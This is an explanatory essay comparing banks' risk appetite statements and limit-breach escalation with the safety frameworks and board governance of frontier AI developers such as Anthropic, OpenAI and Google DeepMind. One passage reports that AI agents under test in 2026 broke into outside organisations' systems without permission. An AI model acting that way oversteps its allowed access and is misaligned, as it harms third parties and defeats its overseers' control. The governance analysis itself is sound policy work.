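# Risk appetite statements and the escalation of limit breaches at frontier AI developers

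## What risk appetite means, and why it is being considered for AI developers

A risk appetite statement sets out how much risk, and which kinds, a company's board of directors will let the company accept in pursuit of its aims. Large banks have one because their supervisors expect it. A supervisor here means a public authority with continuing access to a company's internal information and the power to demand changes. Under the statement, the company has a measurable limit for each activity or type of risk, and a procedure for telling senior people when a limit is breached.

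Frontier AI developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, face a similar decision. Whenever they deploy a new model, there is some chance that it will cause serious harm, for instance by helping a criminal attack a computer network. Management usually has strong commercial reasons to go ahead. The board therefore has to decide how much risk of serious harm management may take when it deploys a model, and how the board would find out if management had taken more. Bank supervisors worked out an answer to both questions after the 2008 financial crisis, though banks have been uneven in putting it into practice.

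### Capacity, appetite, limit and profile

Until 2013, banks and their supervisors often used the same risk terms for different things. In November of that year, the Financial Stability Board (FSB), an international body that coordinates the work of national financial authorities, published standard definitions. Its *Principles for An Effective Risk Appetite Framework* distinguishes four quantities. Risk capacity is the most risk an institution could take with its current resources before breaking a constraint such as regulatory capital requirements. Risk appetite is the total amount and the types of risk the institution is willing to take within that capacity. Risk limits divide the appetite among business lines, subsidiaries and categories of risk. The risk profile is the institution's actual exposure at a given moment.

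Suppose a small bank has $100 million of capital, the owners' money that absorbs losses, and the law requires it to keep at least $70 million. Its risk capacity is the $30 million it could lose without breaking that rule. The board decides that the bank should lose no more than $20 million even in a very bad year, which is its risk appetite. The board then splits the $20 million into limits for each activity, and the risk department estimates what each activity would lose if the very bad year came now.

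| Activity | Limit ($ million) | Estimated loss today ($ million) |
|---|---|---|
| Commercial property loans | 12 | 13 |
| Home mortgages | 5 | 3 |
| Trading | 3 | 1 |
| Whole bank | 20 (appetite) | 17 (profile) |

The bank as a whole is inside its appetite. Property lending is nevertheless $1 million over its limit, which makes it a breach, even though every borrower may still be paying on time. The gap of $10 million between capacity and appetite is deliberate: the FSB's *Thematic Review on Risk Governance* (2013) advises firms to leave such a buffer. Firms in that review disagreed about a case like the property loans. Some let a business line run over so long as the total stayed within the appetite, and others allowed no departure at all. (Adding up the column is also a simplification. Losses in one line can set off losses in another, and the FSB asks institutions to allow for that when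 they set limits.)

In its February 2013 review, the FSB tied risk capacity to regulatory constraints, such as capital, and to constraints from other stakeholders, such as dividend payments. By November it had widened the definition to include the institution's technical infrastructure, expertise, skill at managing risk, and obligations to customers and others. Under the wider definition, a bank that cannot monitor a product properly has little capacity for it, however much capital it holds. This definition is easier to apply to a technology company than a purely financial one would be.

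### From the 2008 crisis to the 2013 Principles

Interest in risk appetite began with a finding by the Senior Supervisors Group, a forum of bank supervisors from seven countries, including the United States, the United Kingdom and Germany. For *Risk Management Lessons from the Global Banking Crisis of 2008* (2009), the group asked twenty major financial firms to grade their own risk management against recommendations from earlier studies, then interviewed fifteen of them. The firms reported that they complied, fully or partly, with most of the recommendations, but the supervisors thought these grades too generous. In *Risk Management Lessons from the Global Banking Crisis*, Rutledge (2009), who chaired the group, listed the weaknesses it had found. The first was that some boards and senior managers had failed to set a level of risk acceptable to the firm, measure it and keep to it.

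A year later the group put the point more strongly, writing of "most" boards where Rutledge had written "some". The Senior Supervisors Group's *Observations on Developments in Risk Appetite Frameworks and IT Infrastructure* (2010) also noted that there had been little evidence that boards received definite information on how the risks their firms were running compared with the risks they had meant to run. This is the second half of the board's problem, since a board can choose a sensible figure and still not know whether the firm is above it. Computer systems were part of the trouble, because many firms could not add up their exposures across the whole business quickly or accurately. Directors were also part of it. Looking back on the crisis, the FSB described boards whose members often had little experience of finance, gave the work too little time and deferred too much to management, and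 whose briefing papers were bulky and hard to follow.

Supervisors had missed it too. The FSB's *Intensity and Effectiveness of SIFI Supervision* (2011) repeated a 2010 admission that, until the crisis, supervisors had generally judged risk management to be acceptable at systemically important financial institutions (SIFIs), whose failure could damage the wider economy.

A 2010 report by the Senior Supervisors Group suggests that written risk appetite statements helped some firms. The group met directors and executives at fourteen global institutions. Most had a statement by then, but more than half reported that theirs had been in force for a year or less. One firm had adopted the principle that its board and senior managers must understand every risk it took, so it gave up a profitable business that it did not understand well. The same business later caused other firms heavy losses in the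 crisis. Another firm had halved its stock of subprime assets because its framework required it to shrink activities outside its core. These examples show what a statement could do, but they are weak evidence that it does so reliably, because the firms gave the accounts themselves, anonymously, once everybody knew which bets had gone wrong. Other firms, mostly those with less developed frameworks, could not point to any particular decision that the framework had influenced.

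By October 2011 the FSB still saw few risk appetite frameworks that firms could act on and measure themselves against. It said a successful framework needed limits that could make a firm leave an activity or cut the capital it gives to a product, and that could also help the firm decide when to expand. The FSB added that many firms had learned to write a risk appetite statement, but supervisors saw little change in how people at those firms behaved.

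The FSB then ran a fuller review, sending questionnaires to its member countries and to 36 banks and broker-dealers, and published the results in February 2013. Firms had improved considerably, often beyond what their national supervisors required, but nearly half did not meet all of the FSB's criteria for the risk management function. Results on risk appetite were uneven. The Global Treasurer's *FSB Calls for More Work on Risk Governance* (2013), a trade-press summary of the review, reports that very few firms could give clear examples of using their framework in a strategic decision. More than four years after the crisis, the most common failing had shifted from lacking a risk appetite document to having one and not using it.

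The review recommended guidance on what an effective framework contains, and a common set of terms. The FSB published a draft for comment in July 2013 and the final Principles on 18 November. The FSB (2013) reported that respondents mostly supported the draft, but they wanted to know whether the risk appetite had to cover every subsidiary and business unit in a banking group or only some of them.

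### Guidance and binding rules

The Principles are guidance, which the FSB presented as a paper to assist supervisors, and their provisions almost always use the word "should". They are addressed first to the largest institutions, and smaller ones are to apply them in proportion to their size and complexity. Under the Principles, supervisors should also take steps to see that institutions meet them. Any legal force has to come from a national authority acting under national law.

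In the United States, for example, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, began a programme of "heightened expectations" for large institutions in 2010 and turned it into formal guidelines in 2014. In adopting them, the OCC (2014) cited both the FSB's February review and the Principles in a footnote, but its own programme was older than either, so the American and international guidelines developed in parallel. The central duty, as the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) summarises it, is that a bank within the guidelines' scope should have a formal, written framework for governing risk, based on a written statement of its risk appetite. The OCC (2023) text has a separate heading for breaches of risk limits. Despite their name, the guidelines rest on a statute that authorises the agency to prescribe enforceable standards, as the OCC (2026)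 observed of a companion set under the same law.

National rules can also loosen. The American guidelines apply to banks with at least $50 billion in assets, and in December 2025 the OCC (2025) proposed raising that threshold to $700 billion to reduce the regulatory burden and focus on the banks that pose the greatest risk. It could still apply the guidelines to a smaller bank whose operations were highly complex or unusually risky. The OCC's list of 2026 bulletins showed no final version by 13 November (OCC, 2026), so the $50 billion threshold apparently still stands. If the proposal is adopted, the guidelines will no longer apply to many large American banks, even though the wording of the Principles will be unchanged.

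### Frontier AI developers and their safety frameworks

AI developers have no equivalent of the Principles, but they do have safety frameworks, which are published policies on how a company will handle the most severe risks from its models. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and OpenAI's Preparedness Framework are the best known. These policies rely mainly on capability thresholds, levels of ability at which the company promises stronger safeguards or a fresh decision. A threshold might be the point at which a model could give an untrained person real help in making a biological weapon. The company tests its new models for these abilities, and if a model appears to have reached a threshold, the company must take the steps set out in the framework before continuing work or release.

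A capability threshold is similar to a bank's limit in that both attach a consequence to a measured value. But the threshold describes what a model can do, not how much harm the company is prepared to risk in total, which is the figure a bank's board has to approve. Two models with identical abilities can carry very different risks, depending on who uses them, for what, and with what safeguards.

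Deployment risk is the chance and size of serious harm from putting a model to use, whether externally or internally. External deployment means offering the model to customers or the public. Internal deployment means using it inside the company, for example to write software or help with research on the next model, and it can begin long before outsiders know the model exists. A board that looked only at public launches would therefore miss part of the company's exposure.

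One reason to look to banks is that outsiders can see little of what AI developers do. In *The Case for Supervising Frontier AI Developers*, written for the research organisation GovAI, Wills argues that governments should oversee these companies roughly as they oversee banks. Officials would read internal documents, interview staff and sit in on meetings, and they could delay a deployment if they found cause. They would also learn of internal uses that the company had not made public. At present, in Wills's view, whether a company deploys a risky model depends on its own judgement or on whatever safety commitment it has made. He prefers flexible oversight to fixed rules partly because he considers many of the gravest risks still speculative.

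Wills concedes that officials might defer too much to an industry that pays far more than they earn, use their discretion arbitrarily, or become a target for hackers. Experience in banking shows that supervision is also expensive. In 2011 the FSB reported that four authorities each devoted the equivalent of between 50 and 155 people a year to a single large institution, and that even the better-staffed authorities had little spare capacity for unexpected problems. A risk appetite statement does not remove the need for supervisors, but it gives them and the company's own directors something definite to check decisions against.

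Events in 2026 made the comparison more relevant in practice. AI agents (models that carry out long tasks with software tools) under test at OpenAI and Anthropic broke into outside organisations' systems without permission, as both companies disclosed. In September, six technology companies signed a voluntary White House accord that, according to the Associated Press, provides for internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. Such a committee will need to know how much risk the company has agreed to accept before it can tell whether management has taken more.

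The comparison with banks is weakest on who bears the harm, because a bank's losses fall first on its own capital, whereas the harms from a model fall mostly on people outside the company. A developer's owners therefore have much less reason of their own than a bank's owners to keep the risk appetite modest.

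## What the statement says and who approves it

The FSB leaves each bank to draft its own risk appetite statement, but the 2013 Principles list what an effective one contains. The earlier example of a small bank whose board would accept losing $20 million in a very bad year shows what each item is for.

### What a bank's statement contains

The statement records the background information and assumptions behind the bank's plans when the board approved them. Suppose the small bank's directors assumed that property prices would hold steady for two years. If prices then fall, readers can see that the $20 million figure depended on an assumption that no longer holds, and the board can reconsider the figure.

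A bank should have a maximum for each material risk and another for the whole institution, in measures that its staff can add together and divide up. The small bank can do this because it measures every risk in dollars lost. If the board had capped property lending by the number of loans and trading by the size of daily swings in results, each cap might have been sensible, but nobody could have worked out how much of the $20 million either activity was using.

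Some risks are hard to quantify. The FSB's examples are damage to reputation, bad conduct towards customers, money laundering and unethical practices. The bank explains in words why it takes or avoids these risks, and sets a boundary or indicator so that staff can still monitor them. For example, a promise to treat customers fairly gives staff nothing to monitor, so the bank might add a rule that they must tell the board about any product on which complaints double within three months.

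The bank should also stress test the statement. Staff assume a specified disaster and calculate its effect on the bank. One of the FSB's examples is the loss of all unsecured borrowing for up to twelve months. The bank does this to learn which events could push it past its risk appetite, or even past its capacity, while it still has time to prepare.

A bank could do all this and then ignore the document, as many did. The FSB therefore asks banks to link the statement to their strategy, their capital and financial plans, and pay. A loan officer whose bonus depends only on the volume of loans will push against any limit, so the board should ensure that pay schemes encourage staff to stay within limits. A bank may spread its risk appetite over several documents, provided that the board gets a compact overview that directors can absorb.

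### Who writes, approves and checks it

The chief risk officer, who heads the department that measures the bank's risks, does most of the drafting. This officer develops the risk appetite with the chief executive and the chief financial officer, then takes it to the board for approval. The three executives then turn it into limits for each part of the business. The chief risk officer monitors those limits independently, and the managers whose units earn the money may not interfere.

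Internal auditors or an outside assessor later examine whether the whole arrangement is well designed and works, including whether the bank's methods of measuring risk are sound. The board should obtain this independent assessment and make sure that the risk and audit departments have enough staff and expertise.

In some banks senior management approves the statement and the board only "receives" or "notes" it. Directors who approve the statement take responsibility for its figures and could have refused them, while directors who note it only acknowledge having seen it. The FSB observed that boards that approve the statement tend to understand their bank's risk appetite better. It gave no numbers, and the cause could run the other way, since directors who already understand risk may be the ones who insist on a vote. A simpler reason to prefer approval is that if the small bank's directors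 have only noted the $20 million, the executives who chose that figure can change it without the board's approval.

A board can also approve a risk appetite statement without scrutinizing it. The FSB advises supervisors to read board minutes and talk to directors to check that the board did not "rubber stamp" management's proposal.

### Whether strong risk functions lower a bank's risk

Ellul and Yerramilli (2013), in *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk*, looked for evidence that this division of work makes a difference. They built an index of the strength and independence of the risk function at about seventy large American bank holding companies, which are companies that own banks. A company scored higher if it had a chief risk officer, if that person was an executive officer and among the five best paid, and if the officer's pay came close to the chief executive's. It also scored higher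 if the board's risk committee had experienced independent directors and met often. They used pay as a measure of authority, reasoning that a chief executive can more easily ignore a junior officer.

Companies that scored higher before the 2008 crisis had fewer bad loans during it, earned more, and gave shareholders better returns. They also had lower tail risk, meaning their shares lost less on the worst days. From 1995 to 2010, a higher score in one year was associated with lower tail risk and a higher return on assets the next year.

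These are correlations. A cautious board may both hire a powerful risk officer and avoid reckless lending, so the officer need not be the cause of the bank's safety. Balasubramanyan, Daniel, Haubrich and colleagues (2019) tried to address this problem in *Causal Impact of Risk Oversight Functions on Bank Risk* by using a change in the law. The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 required bank holding companies with more than $10 billion in assets to have a risk committee on the board, and those with more than $50 billion to appoint a chief risk officer as well. The researchers examined how risk changed at companies the law forced to comply, and compared companies just above each threshold with those just below it. They found that neither the committee nor the officer had a causal effect on risk.

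The two studies are compatible because the 2013 index measures how much standing a risk officer has, while the later study measures what happens when the law makes a reluctant company create the post. Plausibly, a risk officer helps where the directors want one with real power and does little elsewhere. A new title or committee at an AI developer is therefore weak evidence of lower risk by itself.

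### The contents of Anthropic's policy

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), whose version 3.4 took effect on 8 July, is a voluntary policy on catastrophic risks, such as threats to human existence or to the stability of global systems. Alongside it, Anthropic publishes a Frontier Safety Roadmap, which has goals for improving safeguards, and Risk Reports, which come out every three to six months. The reports assess the models Anthropic has released and any internal models that pose significantly greater risks than earlier reports covered. Some parts of a bank's risk appetite statement have counterparts in these documents.

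| Element of a bank's statement | Nearest equivalent at Anthropic |
|---|---|
| Assumptions behind the plans | Risk Reports describe the ways a model might cause catastrophe, and the evidence on each |
| Maximum for each material risk | Four capability thresholds, but no maximum risk |
| Maximum for the whole organisation | An overall assessment in each Risk Report, but no maximum |
| Words for what resists counting | A "strong argument" that the risk is contained |
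| Stress tests | Deliberate attempts to get round the safeguards, by staff and by outsiders who earn rewards |
| Link to strategy | An explanation of why the benefits justify the risks |
| Link to pay | None in the policy |

Some of Anthropic's capability thresholds are quite exact. The threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons covers models that could replace a kind of human expert of whom there are perhaps a few hundred in the world. With such a model, a team with millions of dollars could build a weapon whose consequences might match or exceed those of COVID-19. The threshold for automated research includes a case in which AI progress doubles in speed, plausibly because AI is doing the research. But none of these figures is a probability of catastrophe above which Anthropic would hold a model back.

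The assessments are also mostly expressed in words. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) grades its main claims in terms such as "low" and "very unlikely". One claim is that severe and pervasive misalignment (a model having harmful goals of its own, across most situations) is very unlikely to have escaped notice. Four claims support it, two graded "unlikely" and two "somewhat unlikely". A reader can judge whether these four justify the stronger grade, but cannot check the step by arithmetic or add the result to the risk of a biological attack. The FSB asks banks for measures that can be added in this way.

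The policy forbids rather little outright. For each threshold, Anthropic lists what it plans to do itself and, separately, what it thinks the whole industry should do. It promises to keep protections at least as strong as its present ones against people who want help with chemical or biological weapons. It does not promise to follow the industry recommendations alone. It commits itself to delaying development and deployment in two situations, both involving a model able to automate AI research:

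- Anthropic is clearly ahead of every competitor and cannot yet make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained.
- All competitors with such a model can make that argument, and Anthropic's own precautions fall short of theirs.

In other cases the company says that it would strongly consider a pause.

Earlier versions of the policy went further and committed Anthropic to reducing the risk from its own models to acceptable levels whatever its competitors did. Anthropic defends the change with a collective-action argument that total risk from all developers is what matters to society, and that if a careful developer stopped while others carried on, the least careful would set the pace of development. It therefore allows itself to use a marginal risk analysis, arguing that a model adds relatively little to the danger other companies' models already create.

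Banks have less room to do this, because the FSB lets them consult market practice when they set risk limits but tells them not to base the limits strictly on comparison with their peers. Anthropic's case differs in one respect, since a catastrophe caused by a rival's model would harm the same public. But every developer can make the same argument about the others, and if they all do, the argument does nothing to stop total risk from rising. Anthropic accepts that voluntary policies cannot solve this, and thinks outside bodies with authority over all the leading developers should probably decide whose safety arguments are good enough.

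### Who approves what at Anthropic

Anthropic's chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes to the policy, and the board approves them. The board also consults the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body described below. This appears to meet the FSB's test, because directors vote on the main document. But that document sets no maximum level of risk, so the question of how much risk to accept comes up again with every Risk Report.

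At Anthropic, internal experts draft the report and collect criticism from colleagues. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer then approve it and make the "ultimate determination" on whether the assessment is adequate and on the development or deployment plans that follow. They share their decision with the board and the Trust only afterwards, so in banking terms the directors note the decision but do not approve it.

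A bank's directors approve a limit on risk, and its executives then make loans within that limit without a board vote on each one. At Anthropic, executives both judge the size of the risk and decide whether it is acceptable.

As an exception, both the board and the Trust must explicitly approve the Risk Report if a marginal risk analysis plays a major role in the decision to go ahead. This gives directors a vote where they arguably need it most, when management argues that a serious risk is tolerable because competitors are creating it too. How often they vote depends on who decides whether the analysis played a "major role". The policy does not specifically assign that judgement to anyone, though it makes the Responsible Scaling Officer responsible for interpreting its terms.

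This officer resembles a chief risk officer, with some differences. The job includes approving relevant deployment decisions, checking large contracts against the policy, ensuring that safety work has enough resources, and receiving staff reports of possible violations. The policy does not specify the officer's rank or pay, which Ellul and Yerramilli used, among other facts, to tell a strong risk function from a weak one. The officer also helps approve the decisions whose compliance he or she oversees. In a bank, internal audit is supposed to provide a check from outside the chain of approval.

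Anthropic uses two kinds of outside review. About once a year, it hires a third party to examine whether the company followed its own procedures. This review is not meant to judge whether the outcomes were safe. Reviewers of Anthropic's Risk Reports have a broader job. They assess the quality of the reasoning, the adequacy of the information and the reasons for any redactions. They must have no financial interest in Anthropic, and the company asks them to publish their findings.

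A full review of this broader kind is compulsory only when the report covers a model that has crossed the threshold for automated AI research and the public version leaves out so much that an outside researcher could not meaningfully assess its conclusions. The Trust can also ask for a review at any time. Reviewers have 30 days to comment, and the board and Trust may have finished their own review by then. Anthropic says it is trying to move towards having the external review come first.

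### The Long-Term Benefit Trust and the board's risk committee

A bank's shareholders normally elect its directors. At Anthropic, that power lies largely with the Trust, which Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* describes as a body of five people with no financial stake in the company. Trustees do not profit from a deployment as the owners do, so they have less reason to appoint directors who will approve it without proper scrutiny.

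The Trust holds a single special share, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*, an article on the company's prospectus. The trustees can use this share to elect and remove a majority of the directors. NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* points out that they cannot directly dismiss the chief executive and would have to act through the directors they appoint. In April 2026 Anthropic also gave the Trust the power to request outside reviews of Risk Reports and approve the reviewers, and it formally required regular briefings for the trustees.

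The Trust's members have experience in public institutions. *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters article in The Standard on Anthropic's October 2026 registration statement, names the global health leader Neil "Buddy" Shah as chair. Anthropic has announced that Ben Bernanke, who ran the US Federal Reserve during the 2008 crisis, has also joined. The commentator thezvi doubts that this is the right expertise, and in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* calls the Trust a good governance body but not an AI safety one.

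The registration statement shows that Anthropic's board now has a safety and risk committee. The Standard reports that its members are Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drug company Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former White House official. One would expect this committee to examine a risk appetite statement, if Anthropic had one. Version 3.4 of the Responsible Scaling Policy, which predates the filing, does not mention the committee. Where the policy requires a vote, it names the board as a whole.

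Anthropic's seven founders control a company that has 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters, including the election of the directors whom the Trust does not choose. Because the Trust controls the board, stock exchange rules also exempt Anthropic from having an independent nominating committee, and Anthropic is using the exemption to give its president, Daniela Amodei, a seat on that committee. An executive whom the board oversees can therefore help choose some of its directors.

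Accounts differ on who would win a serious dispute. Financial Express stresses that public shareholders lack the final say, which belongs to the founders on general votes and to the Trust on the board majority. But thezvi reads the filing as allowing the founders and employees, acting together, to overrule the Trust. If that reading is correct, the board majority's independence depends partly on the consent of the people it supervises.

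### OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the European code

OpenAI announced in August 2026 that it would rewrite its Preparedness Framework. The April 2025 version sets two capability thresholds, High and Critical, for each of three dangers: biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that improves itself. OpenAI may not release a model that reaches High until safeguards sufficiently minimise the risk of severe harm. If a model reaches Critical, OpenAI also needs such safeguards during development. A staff group makes a recommendation, and the chief executive or a delegate decides. A board committee oversees the process, and the board can reverse the decision.

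OpenAI's 2025 framework defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars of economic damage, but OpenAI gave no figure for an acceptable probability of such harm. A director who wanted to know whether safeguards had "sufficiently" reduced that probability would have to rely on the judgement of the staff and the chief executive.

The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework uses thresholds called Critical Capability Levels. When a model reaches one, staff write a safety case, a structured argument that safeguards have reduced the risk to an acceptable level. The model cannot be generally released until an appropriate corporate governance body finds the safety case adequate. The framework does not require that body to be the board of Alphabet, Google's parent company, and does not define "acceptable" numerically.

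Many companies in the industry do not state a maximum level of risk. *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray, Campos and colleagues, 2025) graded the frameworks of twelve companies against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in other dangerous industries. The scores ranged from 8% to 35%, and nearly all the companies failed to define a risk tolerance in numbers. The grades cover only the documents, so a company with a vague policy may still behave cautiously. They also predate Anthropic's February 2026 rewrite, though that rewrite did not include a numerical risk tolerance.

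The European Union has asked developers for something closer to a bank's risk appetite statement. Its General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (2025) is a voluntary way for companies to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Companies that sign the safety chapter must write down and justify their acceptance criteria, the rules they use to decide whether a severe risk is acceptable. For each such risk, they define measurable tiers, with a safety margin for uncertainty. If a risk is not acceptable, they must take further measures, which can include restricting or withdrawing the model.

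However, companies may define the tiers by what a model can do, without estimating the probability of harm, so a developer can meet the requirement with capability thresholds much like those it already has. The code requires companies to explain where they set their limits, which is useful to a board, but lets them choose those limits.

### Arguments or numbers

One reason Anthropic asks its staff for a strong argument rather than a fixed result is that tests go out of date. In October 2024 the company stopped specifying tests in advance, partly because its most accurate ones changed too often for the board to approve each one. It also dropped a requirement for a sixfold buffer between the models it tested and a capability threshold, because the science could not support such an exact margin. In a review of its first year under the policy, Anthropic admitted that its tests in one field had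 not been explicitly designed to establish that buffer.

Anthropic's decisions have since come to depend more on judgement. When it assessed Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, it concluded that the model had not crossed a threshold for automating AI research, but added that ruling this out with confidence was getting harder and that the assessments were more subjective than it would like. Experience also persuaded the company that a fixed list of safeguards for future models would be too rigid.

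In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive also objects to treating the danger as a fixed probability (Amodei, 2026). He argues that the size of the risk depends on how developers train, test and safeguard their models. He thinks the right choices can make it "very small", though never zero, and says that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely.

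Critics reply that this leaves outsiders with little to hold the company to. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thezvi argues of version 3.0 that a policy built on flexibility and strong arguments, which the company can change at any time, ultimately depends on trust. Anthropic concedes part of the point, acknowledging that developers may have very different ideas of a good risk assessment. The Trust's later power to call in outside reviewers helps somewhat, since a sceptic can now examine the argument, but the reviewer also has no agreed maximum to compare it with.

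Anthropic's reasons are stronger objections to fixed tests and fixed safeguards than to a fixed maximum level of risk. A board could set the largest chance of catastrophe it would accept and still let staff use current evidence to argue that a particular model fell below it. Amodei's point about choices isn't an objection to a maximum either, because a bank's losses also depend on how well its managers behave, and that is much of the reason for giving them a limit.

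The serious difficulty is measuring the risk. If nobody can estimate the chance of a catastrophe to within a factor of ten, a numerical limit may give false comfort, and staff under pressure to release a model could settle on an estimate just below it. Verbal grades do not remove that uncertainty, and they make disagreement harder to notice. Two directors can both vote to accept a "very small" risk when one means a chance of one in a hundred and the other means one in a million.

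## How much deployment risk a board could accept

Bank directors can work out their bank's capacity for risk from its accounts and the law, so they only have to choose how much of it to use. The directors of an AI developer have no such figure to start from and would have to find one elsewhere before they could write a risk appetite statement.

### From capital to appetite

The small bank in the earlier example has $100 million of capital and must keep $70 million, which leaves a capacity of $30 million. The legal minimum depends partly on what the bank owns. *Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (Mehta, 2026) describes how Basel III, the international rules that followed the 2008 crisis, requires banks with riskier assets to hold more capital.

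For the stress test, the bank's staff might assume that property prices fall by a third while unemployment doubles. They work out how many borrowers would stop paying, how much the bank would recover by selling the properties, and what its trading positions would lose. In this scenario, the bank as it stands today would lose $17 million.

The board decides how large the estimated loss may be. Setting the limit at $20 million keeps $10 million in reserve, so the actual loss could exceed a $20 million estimate by 50% before the bank broke the law. Directors who trusted the estimate less would keep a larger reserve and lend less.

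A bank's board can use the bank's capital to judge how much the bank can lose, and the same capital absorbs losses when they occur. It does not cover all the harm from a large bank's failure, which can also hurt borrowers, employees and taxpayers. Governments require a minimum amount of capital partly for that reason, so a bank's risk capacity already reflects a public decision about how much danger the bank may create for others.

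### Why a developer's own funds set no ceiling

If a developer worth $500 billion released a model that helped somebody start a pandemic that killed five million people and cost $10 trillion, its owners would lose at most $500 billion. They would lose the same amount if the damage were a twentieth as large, and no amount of capital would bring back the dead. A board that calculated capacity as a bank does would be measuring how much harm the company could pay for, which is far less than the harm the public could suffer.

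*Tort law can play an important role in mitigating AI risk*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that most of the expected harm from AI probably lies in cases where nobody could practically enforce an award of damages. These include human extinction and lesser catastrophes in which the courts still work but the damages are too large to collect.

Stricter liability would narrow the gap. The Future of Life Institute (2026), a campaign group, wants developers of the most powerful models to be liable for catastrophic harm even without proof of carelessness. Its definition of such harm covers at least 100 deaths, 500 serious injuries or $1 billion of property damage, in one event or over 12 months, as well as significant disruption of critical infrastructure. Such a law would give directors a strong financial reason to prevent a $2 billion accident. But it would give them little more reason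 to prevent a $10 trillion accident than a $1 trillion one, because either would bankrupt the company.

The FSB's wider definition of capacity does not give a board a ceiling either, because the board cannot work out an acceptable number of deaths by subtracting a buffer from the company's expertise or technical systems.

### Probability and severity

*A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) proposes that a developer begin by setting a risk tolerance, a level of risk it commits not to exceed. Ideally, the developer would express this as probability multiplied by severity over a period of time. If severity is hard to quantify, it would describe the harmful event in words and put a number only on the probability. The paper's example allows at most a 10% chance per year that a language model enables someone to damage critical infrastructure. This figure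 is only illustrative, and it is rather permissive, since a 10% chance each year amounts to about a 65% chance of at least one such attack over ten years.

Multiplying probability by severity gives an expected value, the average harm per year over a very long run of similar years. Suppose that each year a model creates a 1-in-10,000 chance of an event that kills 1,000 people and a 1-in-a-million chance of an event that kills 10 million. The first risk amounts to 0.1 expected deaths a year and the second to 10, a hundred times as many, even though the second event is a hundred times less likely. Directors who considered only likelihood would spend their time on the smaller risk.

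Expected deaths can mislead a board. A ceiling of 10 expected deaths a year would allow a 1-in-a-million annual chance of losing 10 million people. It would also allow ten deaths every year from bad medical advice, for example. The company could investigate those ten deaths and fix the product, but a fix after the catastrophe would come too late for the 10 million. A board might reasonably accept one of these risks and refuse the other, but if the ceiling is its only rule, it has to treat them alike.

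Regulators usually deal with this by setting a separate ceiling on likelihood for each size of disaster. In *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) reviewed such rules in aviation, nuclear power, shipping and other industries, and found that rules about deaths more often use several pairs of likelihood and severity than a single pair. An AI developer's board could do the same. Both sets of ceilings below start from a 1-in-10,000 chance of 1,000 deaths (the figures are invented).

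| Deaths in one event | Highest yearly chance, proportional | Highest yearly chance, steeper |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 100,000 | 1 in 1 million | 1 in 100 million |
| 10 million | 1 in 100 million | 1 in 1 trillion |

Every row of the proportional column comes to 0.1 expected deaths, so a board that chose it would give a death in a catastrophe the same weight as any other. A board might prefer the steeper column if it thought that very large disasters do damage beyond the deaths, for instance by bringing down governments. The 1-in-a-million chance of 10 million deaths is 100 times the proportional column's limit and a million times the steeper one's. Staff can calculate those multiples, but the directors would have to choose between the columns because the choice is a moral judgement.

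A common unit such as deaths also lets a board compare different kinds of danger. Koessler and colleagues note that a company that sets its capability thresholds one by one may accidentally tolerate far more risk from one ability than from another. US rocket launch regulators used to set separate ceilings of 30 in a million for debris, toxic release and blast. They later replaced these with a single ceiling of 1 in 10,000 for all three combined, about the same total. A developer's board would probably do the reverse, choosing a total and then dividing it among the dangers.

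### What other industries accept

In American aviation, a failure that would prevent safe flight and landing should occur less than once in a billion flight hours. Campos and colleagues calculate that this equals one failure in about 114,000 years of continuous flying by a single aircraft. Britain's nuclear regulator treats a member of the public's annual risk of death from a plant as unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 and broadly acceptable below 1 in a million.

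Many industries use two boundaries like the nuclear ones. An operator whose risk falls between them must reduce it until the expense and effort of reducing it further would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit. This standard would give a board something to ask of management when a model is neither clearly safe enough nor clearly too dangerous, though critics call it vague.

A developer could not just copy the numbers, because their meaning depends on the unit of measurement. If a model handled a billion conversations a day, a one-in-a-billion chance of catastrophe per conversation would mean about one catastrophe a day. An annual ceiling for the whole company makes more sense, but the board still has to decide which harms to count. Koessler and colleagues note that a 12-month period would suit the business cycle but could leave out a biological weapon that takes several years to build.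 They also note that American nuclear regulators count people within 1 mile of a plant for one limit and within 50 miles for another, whereas misuse of an AI model can harm people anywhere in the world.

A familiar safety standard also looks much less strict given AI's worldwide reach. Many regulators cap each person's risk of death at 1 in a million a year. If a model exposed all eight billion people on Earth to that risk, the expected toll would be 8,000 deaths a year.

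Regulators disagree widely about the acceptable risk of disasters that kill many people at once. For an event with 1,000 deaths, the acceptable yearly chance ranges from 1 in a million to 1 in 100 billion. British rules on transporting dangerous substances treat 1 in 10,000 as unacceptable, while Swiss rules for fixed installations and tunnels treat 1 in a billion as unacceptable. The starting point in the table above is at the British limit and 100,000 times the Swiss one. A promise to follow "industry practice" would therefore do little to limit the risk a board could accept.

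A board could weigh the risks of deployment against its benefits, which few regulators have done systematically. Shipping regulators, borrowing a ratio from aviation, estimated how much benefit should accompany the risk of one death and used company revenue to measure that benefit. Koessler and colleagues object that an AI developer's revenue may leave out much of its value to society, such as scientific advances. Revenue would also be a poor guide because a developer that earned more could impose more risk on people who had bought nothing from it.

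### Estimating the chance of misuse

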